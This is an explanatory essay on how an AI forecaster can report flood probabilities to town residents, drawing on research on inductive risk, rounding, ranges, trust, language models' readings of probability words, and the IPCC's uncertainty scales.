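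A single figure is dangerous when it hides others that disagree with it. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A policymaker who read only one study would not have known about this disagreement. Residents who consult several AI assistants may not discover such disagreements either, since Spiro found that the errors of models from different companies were strongly correlated.

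### Where the forecast stops and values begin

The range of forecasts matters more to some residents than to others, depending on their decision thresholds. Suppose the town's engineer now estimates that a flood would cause £100m of damage. Assume for now that water topping the defence always causes such a flood, and that the wall would prevent it. The £30m wall is then worthwhile if the probability of water topping the defence is above 30/100, or 30%.

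An accountant who counts only these sums therefore has a decision threshold of 30%. A swimmer who would lose a beach she values at £15m adds that to the cost of building, which gives a threshold of £45m/£100m, or 45%. A nurse who adds £50m for harm to people to the cost of a flood gets £30m/£150m, or 20%.

| Resident | Cost of building | Cost of a flood | Threshold | Vote at 37.4% | Vote across 22% to 55% |
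|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | £30m | £100m | 30% | Build | Changes at 30% |
| Swimmer | £45m | £100m | 45% | Don't build | Changes at 45% |
| Nurse | £30m | £150m | 20% | Build | Always build |

At 37.4%, all three know how to vote, though they don't all vote the same way. Across the full range of the twenty runs, only the nurse's vote stays the same. The accountant and the swimmer need to know which runs to believe, which they can discuss with the engineer.

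The range doesn't matter to a voter with no opinion about why the runs differ, because that voter can give them equal weight and use the average. But the runs differ mainly over sea-level rise, so a resident with good reason to trust the slower estimates should use a figure nearer 22%. The harbour master's estimate of 60% would justify building at all three thresholds.

A vote also reveals little about a person's values. Someone who counts both the beach and the harm to people has a threshold of 45/150, or 30%, the same as the accountant who counts neither. A system that inferred residents' values from their votes, or their votes from one thing they cared about, would often be wrong.

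The assumption that every topping causes £100m of damage matters far more than the ".4" in 37.4%. If half of toppings caused that much damage and the rest caused none, the expected loss would fall from £37.4m to £18.7m, and the accountant would vote against the wall. The council asked about water because a gauge can measure it, but for the vote it should also have asked about damage.

Some residents may refuse to use a probability they consider baseless, and Stirling mentions decision rules that don't need one. A cautious voter could choose the option whose worst case is less bad. The worst case is £30m with the wall and £100m without it, so the accountant would build. Another rule is to minimise regret, the gap between the result you get and the best you could have had. An unnecessary wall means a regret of £30m, while a flood without a wall means a regret of £70m, so the accountant would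 still build.

Both rules still imply probabilities. In a choice like this one, the worst-case rule produces the same vote as believing a flood is certain, and the regret rule produces the same vote as believing it has a 50% chance. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, reports the statistician Abraham Wald's general result that minimising the worst expected loss usually amounts to assuming the least favourable probabilities. A system that offers residents such a rule should tell them which probability the rule implies.

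### Can a forecaster leave values to the voters?

The thresholds seem to let the forecaster supply the probability and residents supply the values. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the two tasks can be separated in this way. They call the problem "inductive risk", after the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't leave value judgments to others. They have to accept or reject hypotheses, and since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. An AI system that writes "the present defence is adequate" has decided for the whole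 town that the evidence is strong enough.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. A physician deciding whether to give a polio vaccine to a child needs stronger evidence that the batch contains no active virus than a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would not suit them both, but each can weigh a probability against the consequences of being wrong. The swimmer and the nurse can use the council's forecast in the same way.

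Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but admitted that Rudner's point was one of the most serious difficulties for the view.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas revived Rudner's argument with a real case. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and disagreed about how many rats had liver cancer. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks people's lives. Maine weakened its water standards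 based on a re-examination that industry had paid for. Values may therefore affect the data before anyone has a probability to report, and Douglas argues that adding an error estimate only pushes the judgement back a level, where people are less likely to notice it.

AI forecasters involve many such judgements. For example, Alur and colleagues' correction is a technical setting meant to improve accuracy, but it would put the town's figure at 29%, just below the accountant's threshold, and reverse the accountant's vote.

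Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that careful wording can solve the problem. Scientists don't have to choose one reading of the slides. They can report results for several readings, or say only that an outcome is possible given what they know. They can keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as facts everybody relies on, such as plutonium being toxic or Africa being larger than Australia. Douglas had objected in a later book that even a statement of uncertainty might be wrong, and that treating this possibility as unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz agrees that some statements of uncertainty carry a serious chance of error, but thinks that sufficiently weak ones leave almost nothing to get wrong.

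Betz's solution only partly works for a forecaster, because a statement weak enough to be safe may be too weak to use. "It is possible that water will top the defence" is beyond dispute but doesn't help the accountant. Like other vague doubt, it also favours leaving things as they are. Betz acknowledges that heavily hedged advice might lead to worse decisions or be ignored, but notes that critics have offered little detailed evidence for this.

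Other critics of Rudner's argument doubt that adding values would help. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) say the argument shows only that scientists can be wrong, which doesn't by itself give social values a role in weighing evidence. They expect such values to make scientific disagreements harder to resolve. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) adds that scientists are badly placed to make decisions for society. MacGillivray (2019) would put value judgements in a separate, structured analysis of the decision instead of leaving them hidden in the risk assessment.

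Jeffrey's division of labour is a good default, because a developer who has never visited the town is even worse placed than a scientist to make its decisions. It also prevents double counting. If the system raised its forecast to 45% "to be safe", the nurse would count the harm to people a second time, because the nurse's threshold already allows for it. Douglas is still right that technical choices can favour one side, so developers should disclose a choice whenever a reasonable alternative would move the forecast across somebody's threshold. The correction from 37.4% to 29% meets that condition, but most of the hundreds of other settings in the system probably don't.

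Douglas and Betz also agree on more than their titles suggest. Betz points out that Douglas recommends stating conclusions conditionally on values, and Betz considers such statements value-free. An AI forecaster can write one for any resident who supplies a figure, such as "If you value the beach at £15m, the wall is worthwhile only above 45%."

### Comparing what each option would do

To compare the wall with its alternatives, residents need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a flood if the town raises the existing defence by half a metre. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because it reflects both the effect of a policy and the circumstances in which people adopt it. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 how the American economy will do in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. A bad economy might help them win and then continue, so the forecast could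 be gloomy even if their victory did no harm.

The same thing could happen in the town. Suppose the sea is equally likely to rise fast or slowly, and that raising the defence would cut the chance of a flood from 50% to 30% if it rises fast and from 25% to 15% if it rises slowly. On average, the work cuts the chance by 15 points, from 37.5% to 22.5%. Now suppose the town tends to act only when the sea is visibly rising fast, so that a fast rise has an 80% chance in futures where the town raises the defence and a 20% chance in futures where it doesn't. The conditional forecasts of a flood are then 27% with the work and 30% without it. Both are correct, but a resident who compared them would think the work cuts the chance by only 3 points.

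A causal forecast avoids this by changing the policy and keeping everything else the same. Alexander reports that forecasters could approximate one by combining many conditional forecasts, each for a different set of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on including the circumstances that matter. If the system left out the speed of sea-level rise, it could run all 1,024 combinations and still underrate the work.

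Little is known about how well AI systems handle such questions. Companies including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic offer conditional forecasts, though AI systems did poorly in the Forecasting Research Institute's test. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but wouldn't guess whether today's systems beat an average smart person. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

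Conditional forecasts are hard to test because nobody can score one if its condition never comes about, and nobody can replay the years to 2040 with a different defence. The institute's researchers are therefore using *Freeciv*, a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which they can load a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar for games and coasts, although coasts are harder to predict. Until there are better results, a system that compares the town's options should tell residents that its comparisons have a weaker record than its ordinary forecasts.

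### When to close a question

Keeping everything open would be as unhelpful as closing everything. Stirling writes in *Towards a more convivial politics of science* that closure "is not intrinsically bad" and is how everyday government gets things done, and in *How politics closes down uncertainty* that without it leaders may face instability and paralysis. In both essays, Stirling objects to hidden pressure to close questions and to leaders who present their own choices as the verdict of science.

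Settled facts are the easiest case, and the system should state them plainly. A good test, based on Betz's comparison with everyday certainties, is whether a claim is as well established as others that people act on without checking. The system does not need to attach a probability to last January's tide gauge reading or to the fact that carbon dioxide is a greenhouse gas. Designers have to work at this because language models tend to hedge vaguely.

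A model trained to keep debate open could easily produce false balance, giving two views similar weight when the evidence strongly favours one. A familiar example is a news report that sets one climate scientist against one sceptic, as if experts were evenly divided. If a resident claims that the sea hasn't risen at all, the system should say that the claim is wrong and show the ninety years of measurements, without adding that "some residents disagree". Designers should decide what to leave open claim by claim rather than topic by topic, because people can still debate how fast the sea will rise even though the past rise is settled.

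Manufactured doubt is harder to handle because it resembles honest doubt. Stirling describes tobacco and fossil fuel companies emphasising spurious uncertainties when the evidence turned against them, and notes that calls for "further research" can prolong harmful practices. But official assessments have also been too confident, understating the dangers of asbestos, heavy metals and many pesticides. Stirling finds that in several such cases the first warnings came from outside formal risk assessment. A system that dismissed every challenge to the official view would have rejected those warnings.

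It is better to judge an objection by what the forecast would be if it were correct than by the motives of the person raising it. A hotel owner who wants to keep a sea view may still be right about the tide gauge. "Climate models are uncertain" doesn't lead to any particular figure, so the system can ask for something more specific. An objection that would move the forecast from 37% to 36% may be sound, but the change would cross none of the three residents' thresholds. Evidence for a slow rise in sea level could lower the forecast to 22%, which would change the accountant's vote, so it deserves a hearing whoever pays for it.

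A deadline can force a decision while the facts are still uncertain. Postponing the vote for five years to collect better measurements would leave the town exposed in the meantime, so it is not a neutral choice. If the 37.4% chance is spread evenly over fourteen years, the chance of water topping the defence in the first five is about 15%, an expected loss of roughly £15m. Even if the measurements could prove the wall unnecessary and so save £30m, they would need about an even chance of doing so to make the delay worthwhile. Residents can debate this calculation. For example, the chance in those early years is probably lower, because the sea is still rising, which makes waiting somewhat more attractive.

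Decision-makers can also settle on a choice while keeping their disagreement visible. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has to set one interest rate, but Stirling notes that its reports give members' contrasting recommendations and their reasons. The council could do the same by publishing the result of the vote, the sea-level estimate it relied on, and the measurements that would justify reconsidering the wall.

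### A sorting procedure

An AI forecaster can turn these distinctions into a routine that it follows before it writes an answer:

1. Split the request into questions that people could answer separately. "Should we build the wall?" becomes questions about past sea level, future sea level, flood damage, building costs, the other options, and what residents value.
2. State settled facts plainly, with their source, and say what evidence would reopen them. Don't add a doubt merely to appear balanced.
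3. Check that the event in the forecast is the one people care about. If the council asked about water topping the defence but residents fear damage to their homes, forecast the damage as well.
4. Give a probability for each open question of fact, and look for a record of similar forecasts. Where there is none, name the assumption that matters most and show how the figure changes with it.
5. Forecast the same outcome for every serious option, including doing nothing and waiting, while keeping outside conditions the same. Ask residents whether an option is missing.
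6. Leave questions of value to the residents. Show how different values lead to different thresholds, and let people enter their own.
7. Compare the range of forecasts with those thresholds. Give most space to the disagreements that could change somebody's vote, and mention the others briefly.
8. Give the date of the decision, the cost of waiting beyond it, and which parts of the choice people could reverse later.

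## Choosing between an exact number, a range and words

An AI forecaster can express a probability as an exact number, a range or words. The council's leaflet could say that the chance of water topping the defence is "37.4%", that the chance is "about 40%, with estimates from 22% to 55%", or that the event is "fairly unlikely". Dhami and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, reviewed the research and found that most people prefer to give forecasts in words but receive them in numbers. The evidence mostly supports using numbers, although readers don't need the decimal place in "37.4%".

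### What readers lose when they get words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) presents this as an extreme case of describing probabilities in vague words, which is still common in foreign policy.

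People may agree on a phrase but disagree about what it means. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, writing in a National Academy of Sciences magazine, recalls that American intelligence analysts once jointly called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The accountant, the swimmer and the nurse would all vote for the sea wall at 80%, but at 20% the accountant and the swimmer would vote against it and the nurse would be undecided.

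Fischhoff argues that experts should give decision-makers a number, because people who don't get one will guess it from the experts' tone. In 2005, Fischhoff and colleagues asked public health experts how likely bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%. Technology experts invited to the same meeting gave higher figures, probably because they had seen how worried the health experts were. But even a low probability was enough to worry the health experts, because they expected the disease to kill 15% of the people who caught it. A resident who hears only that the engineer is "seriously concerned" about the sea could make the same mistake.

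Fischhoff also questions the claim that the public can't cope with probabilities. People have a feeling for what 70% means in a rain forecast, but they are often unsure whether it refers to the share of the day, the share of the area or the chance of any measurable rain. The council should therefore first write "the chance that water tops the defence at least once before 2040", and then consider the figure.

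Words can also push readers towards a decision. Dhami and Mandel say a phrase like "a small chance of flooding" makes people think of a flood, while "flooding is unlikely" makes them think of a dry town, even if they would put similar numbers on both. In research on climate-related risks, people took more precautions after reading the first kind of phrase. A council could therefore sway a vote through its choice of phrase without meaning to. Percentages have some of the same problem, since they also tend to make people think of the event happening. Giving the chances of both outcomes, "a 40% chance that water tops the defence and a 60% chance that it doesn't", should help.

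Words come naturally, and Dhami and Mandel accept that they are good enough for most everyday conversation. They can also protect the forecaster's credibility, though this helps the reader less. When an improbable event happens, someone who called it "a small chance" loses less credibility than someone who called it "doubtful". Many writers believe that words are easier for people who are bad with numbers, but the review found little support for this, and people who are good with numbers also understand the words better.

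Another argument for using words is that numbers imply too much rigour. The US National Intelligence Council gave this reason in 2007 for its analysts' use of words. But a guess put into words is still a guess. American intelligence guidelines now define "unlikely" as 20–45%, and those two figures are the nurse's and the swimmer's thresholds. The accountant's threshold is 30%, so learning only that a flood is "unlikely" doesn't help the accountant decide how to vote. David Budescu's studies of the terms in United Nations climate reports show that printing the numbers beside the word helps somewhat.

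### How far to round

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters would lose by being vaguer. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament for an American intelligence research agency, moved each one to the middle of a wider category, and recalculated the Brier scores. With only two categories, which tell a reader roughly as much as "we judge that this will happen", the average score was 31% worse. With three categories it was 12% worse, and with seven it was 2% worse.

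For superforecasters, the average losses were 562%, 236% and 40%. These averages are inflated because a superforecaster's score on an easy question is so close to zero that even a tiny change is a large percentage of it. The median losses were 142%, 55% and 10%. For forecasts between 29% and 42%, the range that includes the town's forecast, using seven categories made superforecasters' scores 7% worse on average.

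Words probably lose more information than this estimate suggests, because the method assumes that every reader translates a word into the middle of its category, and Kennedy didn't. But the average forecast was for only 76 days ahead, so the result may not hold for the sea wall. The result also doesn't justify decimals, because the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels of probability, or one every nine percentage points.

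For a single forecast, rounding a probability from p to q adds the square of the change, (q − p)², to the expected Brier score, so doubling the change quadruples the increase. Rounding 37.4% to 40% adds (0.40 − 0.374)² = 0.0007. Rounding it to 50% adds 0.0159, more than 20 times as much. The expected score without rounding is 0.374 × 0.626 = 0.234, so rounding to 40% makes it 0.3% worse and rounding to 50% makes it 7% worse.

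| Figure the reader uses | Change from 37.4% | Rise in expected Brier score | Whose vote changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0.4 points | 0.00002 | Nobody's |
| 35% | 2.4 points | 0.0006 | Nobody's |
| 40% | 2.6 points | 0.0007 | Nobody's |
| 50% | 12.6 points | 0.0159 | The swimmer's |
| 25% (one possible reading of "unlikely") | 12.4 points | 0.0154 | The accountant's |

The error from printing 40% is about as large as the one the council accepted when it stopped at twenty runs.

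For a voter, the size of a change in the stated probability matters less than whether it crosses their threshold for supporting the wall. If the leaflet said 50%, the swimmer would support a wall that costs £45m by her own estimate to avoid an expected loss of £37.4m, a £7.6m mistake. A resident who puts the cost of a flood at £100m and has a threshold of 38% would change sides at 40%, but would lose only £0.6m because the two options are almost equally good at 37.4%.

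Rounding needs more care near 0% and 100%. Rounding 4% to 0% adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, but residents would conclude that the event can't happen and might skip an easy precaution. When Friedman and colleagues sorted superforecasters' forecasts into seven categories, the forecasts also lost the most accuracy at the two ends of the scale.

Rounding makes a number less accurate, but it can help readers remember and use it. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, gave 1,047 people news stories containing either exact figures, such as 28,752, or round ones, such as 30,000, then asked them to recall the figures and make estimates from them. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the exact value, which put readers of round numbers at a disadvantage. Even so, those readers recalled 68% of the figures correctly,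 against 49% for readers of exact numbers, and got 60% of the estimates right, against 27%.

Most of those figures had five or six digits, whereas a percentage has two. The experiment is therefore a good reason to give the cost of the wall as £30m rather than to the nearest pound, but only a weak reason to prefer 40% to 37%. The stronger evidence against the ".4" comes from Witteman and colleagues, who found that people remembered a cancer risk less well when it had decimals.

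### What a range does to trust

Rounding makes a figure less exact without showing readers how uncertain it is. A range shows the uncertainty, but many experts and officials fear that admitting it will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

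Trust in the figure averaged 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 when people saw it alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The range made no difference to trust in the people who wrote the report, but the vague sentence lowered it from 4.55 to 4.19. Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague sentence by 0.55. People also thought the figure was more uncertain after the vague sentence than after the range, so they may have imagined a larger error than the real one.

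The fifth experiment used a live story on the BBC News website in October 2019. Its 1,531 participants saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. People who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the others did. Adding only "estimated" had no clear effect on how certain the figure seemed, and neither did "around" in an earlier experiment on migration. Residents will probably not learn much from the "about" in "about 40%" by itself.

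Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test early in the Covid pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Their figure, a percentage like the town's, was that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught the virus needed hospital care, with a range from 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source, while a vague sentence lowered both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range also had little effect on trust when the figures were projections of deaths. But Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which a range for future Covid deaths reduced trust in scientists.

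The town's range differs from these because nobody will ever observe the "true" chance of a flood, whereas statisticians can, in principle, count hospital patients and check whether the true figure was inside the range. The range of 22% to 55% shows only how far the twenty runs disagreed, and the leaflet has to explain that. Readers may not work out what the width means. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was hardly changed.

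Ranges can also mislead. Dhami and Mandel report that some people take one end as the most likely value and that others base their decision on the lower end alone. In one experiment, nearly half of the participants who saw a range waited for more information even though waiting was costly. Putting a central figure first should prevent some of these mistakes, though the participants who waited had also seen a central figure. It may also preserve trust. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range lowered trust in the number only when it appeared without a central figure.

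### Keeping the exact figure and stating its resilience

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), Gregory Lewis objects to rounding altogether. He argues that when someone's best guess is 0.37 but they are very unsure of it, writing "roughly 0.4" discards information and still doesn't tell the reader how unsure they are. Lewis would keep the 0.37 and add its resilience, meaning how little the forecaster expects the probability to change with more evidence or thought.

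Two forecasts of 50% can differ in how much further research would change them. One might be the chance that a coin lands heads, and the other the chance that it is before noon in a place you have never heard of. Research won't move the first very far, but a few seconds on the internet will move the second to almost 0% or 100%. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine at 12% and add that another five hours of work would probably move the figure by 6 points. The forecaster can't predict the direction, because anyone who expected the figure to rise should raise it now.

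Lewis argues that extra digits can be useful even if rounding them away causes no detectable loss of accuracy. In the tournament data, researchers found no significant loss when they rounded ordinary forecasters' predictions to the nearest 10 points or superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 5. The (q − p)² formula supports Lewis, since any move away from what the forecaster believes causes some expected loss, but it also shows that the loss can be trivial.

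The town gains far more from knowing how resilient the forecast is than from seeing its exact digits. Suppose again that the chance of a flood is 50% if the sea rises fast and 25% if it rises slowly, and that the two are equally likely. A study that settled how fast the sea will rise would move the forecast 12.5 points up or down from 37.5%. This would improve the expected Brier score by 0.125² = 0.0156, more than 20 times what the council loses by printing 40%. The accountant and the swimmer would both vote for the wall at 50% and against it at 25%. Residents therefore have good reason to want to know that such a study is possible.

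The proposal suits forecasters talking to one another, but it is riskier in a leaflet. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people take exactness as a sign of certainty. Those who do may remember "37.4%" and skip the qualification, which a newspaper may also leave out. People responded only weakly to wider ranges, which suggests that many readers wouldn't take in a statement of resilience either. None of these experiments compared an exact figure with a rounded one when both came with such a statement, so the risk is plausible but hasn't been measured.

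The council can both round the figure and describe its resilience, although Lewis's title presents these as alternatives. It can print "about 40%", explain what could change it, and put 37.4% online for anyone who wants to check the forecaster's score. One of Lewis's better arguments for exact figures is that rounding errors build up when people multiply several estimates, but that applies much more to the engineer's spreadsheet than to a leaflet.

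Developers can measure an AI forecaster's resilience by giving it more time and more sources on a sample of questions and recording how much its forecasts change. The spread of the twenty runs is a poor substitute. All twenty could agree closely because none had found a survey of the sinking north end, and finding it would change every forecast.

### What a language model means by "unlikely"

Words are even less reliable when a language model chooses them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 words and phrases, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They generally gave the other words higher probabilities than people did. For example,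 the models' average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with 37% for people. The gap may be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that is weak.

Readers tend to take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than a model does, so a model that says "flooding is unlikely" will tend to reassure them too much. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because people disagree about what such words mean. Petridis and colleagues suspect that models learn these meanings from their training text, where people use the words in many different ways.

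A model can also be inconsistent when it converts between numbers and words. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. The best model, GPT-5.5, missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than always answering 50. An average error of 4.5 points adds at least 0.002 to the expected Brier score, about three times as much as printing 40% does, even though the same model chose and interpreted the word.

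In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how nine models choose words for given probabilities. They gave each model sets of 100 simulated probabilities for events such as a catastrophic flood. The model then had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The models tended to pick likelihood phrases that overstated the probability, judging by experts' definitions of those phrases.

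This would mislead readers in the opposite direction from the bias that Petridis and colleagues found. Both results could be right, because the two studies used mostly different models and a model may use a word differently when writing than when reading. Making every word a little weaker or stronger won't fix the problem, so a designer has to test the particular model. GPT-5.4 had almost no overall bias and an average error of 8 points, while most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points.

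All nine models were worse at describing certainty than likelihood. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for using the likelihood phrases in a consistent order, but only 0.37 for the certainty phrases, or 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty. The models used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" almost regardless of the data, and giving them the summary statistics didn't help. Avoiding "completely uncertain" was reasonable, because even the least certain predictions in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, less than the 9 points in the town's runs. But the models should still have distinguished wide spreads from narrow ones. A system that calls every forecast "somewhat uncertain" gives residents a vague caveat much like the ones that reduced trust during the experiments on ranges.

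An AI forecaster also has to interpret other people's words. If the engineer's report calls a breach "unlikely", the system must turn that into a probability. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier research in which models gave the same word a higher probability when they already rated the statement it described as likely. The system's interpretation of the engineer's word may therefore reflect little more than its own earlier estimate. The system should look for the number the word was based on and, if there isn't one, tell readers how it interpreted the word.

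### A rule for choosing

For a public decision, an AI forecaster should normally give a rounded number first, then a range, and then the main reason for the range. It should use words to explain the reason and leave the probability to the numbers. The leaflet could read:

> There is about a 40% chance that water will flow over the current defence at least once before 2040, and about a 60% chance that it won't. Our estimates ranged from 22% to 55%, mainly because experts disagree about how fast the sea will rise. Better evidence on that could move the figure by more than 10 points in either direction.

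The system can usually round forecasts between 10% and 90% to the nearest 5 or 10 points. If someone's threshold lies between the exact figure and the rounded one, it should give the nearest whole number instead. Closer to 0% or 100%, it should keep whole numbers, or use a form like "1 in 200" for chances below 1%. The unrounded forecast should go in the public record, so that people can use it in calculations and score it later.

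Sometimes a forecaster cannot justify combining the assumptions into one figure. Dhami and Mandel accept that imprecise numbers may be best when a problem involves several uncertainties and an exact figure would misrepresent them. The leaflet would then give separate figures for a slow and a fast rise in sea level. A word alone is enough in casual conversation, or when people would act the same way under any plausible reading of it.

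Fischhoff recommends showing a message to a few people like its intended readers and asking them to repeat it in their own words. If some say that 40% of the town will flood, the leaflet hasn't defined the event clearly enough. Others may say that there will be no flood because 40% is less than half, or that the real figure is 55% and the council is hiding it. If people want to postpone the vote only because they saw a range, the leaflet should state beside it what the town could lose by waiting. The easiest problem to miss is when a reader repeats "about 40%" perfectly but can't name anything that would change it.

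## Reporting how well founded a forecast is: the IPCC's two scales

A resident who reads "about 40%" can't tell whether the figure comes from ninety years of measurements and a well-tested model or from one newspaper article and a guess. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, addresses this problem with two scales. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, expressed in words tied to numerical ranges. Confidence is a judgement of how sound a finding is, not a probability. An AI forecaster doesn't need the likelihood words because it can print the number. The confidence scale is more useful to it, but the IPCC's version needs some changes first.

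### Evidence first, probability last

In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) tell report authors to first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same finding. Report authors then rate the level of agreement as low, medium or high. They record their reasons in a "traceable account" so that readers can follow the finding back to its sources.

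Together, the two judgements lead to one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula does the conversion. Two teams could give the same combination different levels, but more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. What authors may report depends on where the finding falls in a grid:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
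| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Describe evidence and agreement only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

Confidence rises towards the top right. Authors turn to probability last, and only if they have a basis for it, such as a statistical analysis, model results or a survey of experts. They can then use the likelihood scale:

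| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The same words can also mean different things in different fields. A 37.4% chance is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale but "unlikely" under the American intelligence guidelines.

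When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an exact probability or a range to any of these words. They also say that the probability of an event should be based on high or very high confidence, in which case authors needn't state the confidence. A probability given without a confidence level in an IPCC report is therefore supposed to be well founded. An AI forecaster shouldn't copy this convention, because hardly anyone reading a council leaflet will know about it.

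The guidance also forbids authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The phrase suits a coin toss, where we can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. Someone who answers 50% because they have no idea should report the lack of evidence instead.

### How the scheme developed

*Uncertainty (2022)* traces the IPCC's practice from the first assessment report, in which only the physical scientists used uncertainty terms. The third report had the first common guidance, but the group writing about ways to cut emissions didn't adopt it. For the fourth, each of the three working groups could still choose its own approach. Confidence levels then had numerical definitions, so there were two probability scales that readers could confuse. After an outside review in 2010 criticised the use of confidence for ill-defined outcomes, the new guidance removed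 the numbers from the confidence levels, as the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017) explains.

The 2010 rules still appear to be in force. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), written for a workshop in February, cites them as the basis for confidence statements in the cycle that will produce the Seventh Assessment Report. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft on physical science for August to October, so a revision now would reach authors partway through their work.

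Requiring official terms for uncertainty can also give people a way to obstruct discussion. Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, and in 2021 Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly challenged sentences that used uncalibrated words, such as "dominant". *Uncertainty* describes this as a way of slowing the meeting and raising doubts. German delegates argued that statements of fact needed no rating, which the IPCC's guidance allows when the evidence is overwhelming. A resident could use the same tactic on an AI forecaster by demanding a confidence level for every tide gauge reading.

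The other warning is about knowledge that doesn't fit the scales. The fourth report left the rapid flow of ice sheets out of its assessment, although it noted the omission. That process could matter more to a town planning a sea wall than everything the report quantified.

### What readers make of the likelihood words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how 223 volunteers at an American university understood the IPCC's probability words. Each person read 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from an IPCC report, and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each was meant to convey. One group had no help, a second could look at the IPCC's table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each word.

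Even with the table in front of them, only 6% of people gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly above 90%. The equivalent shares were 16% for "likely" and 24% for "unlikely". People's best estimates were too close to 50%. Awkward wording probably isn't the explanation, because people gave much the same answers whether a term appeared in a plain sentence or a hard one, such as one about how unlikely it was that heatwaves would not become more frequent.

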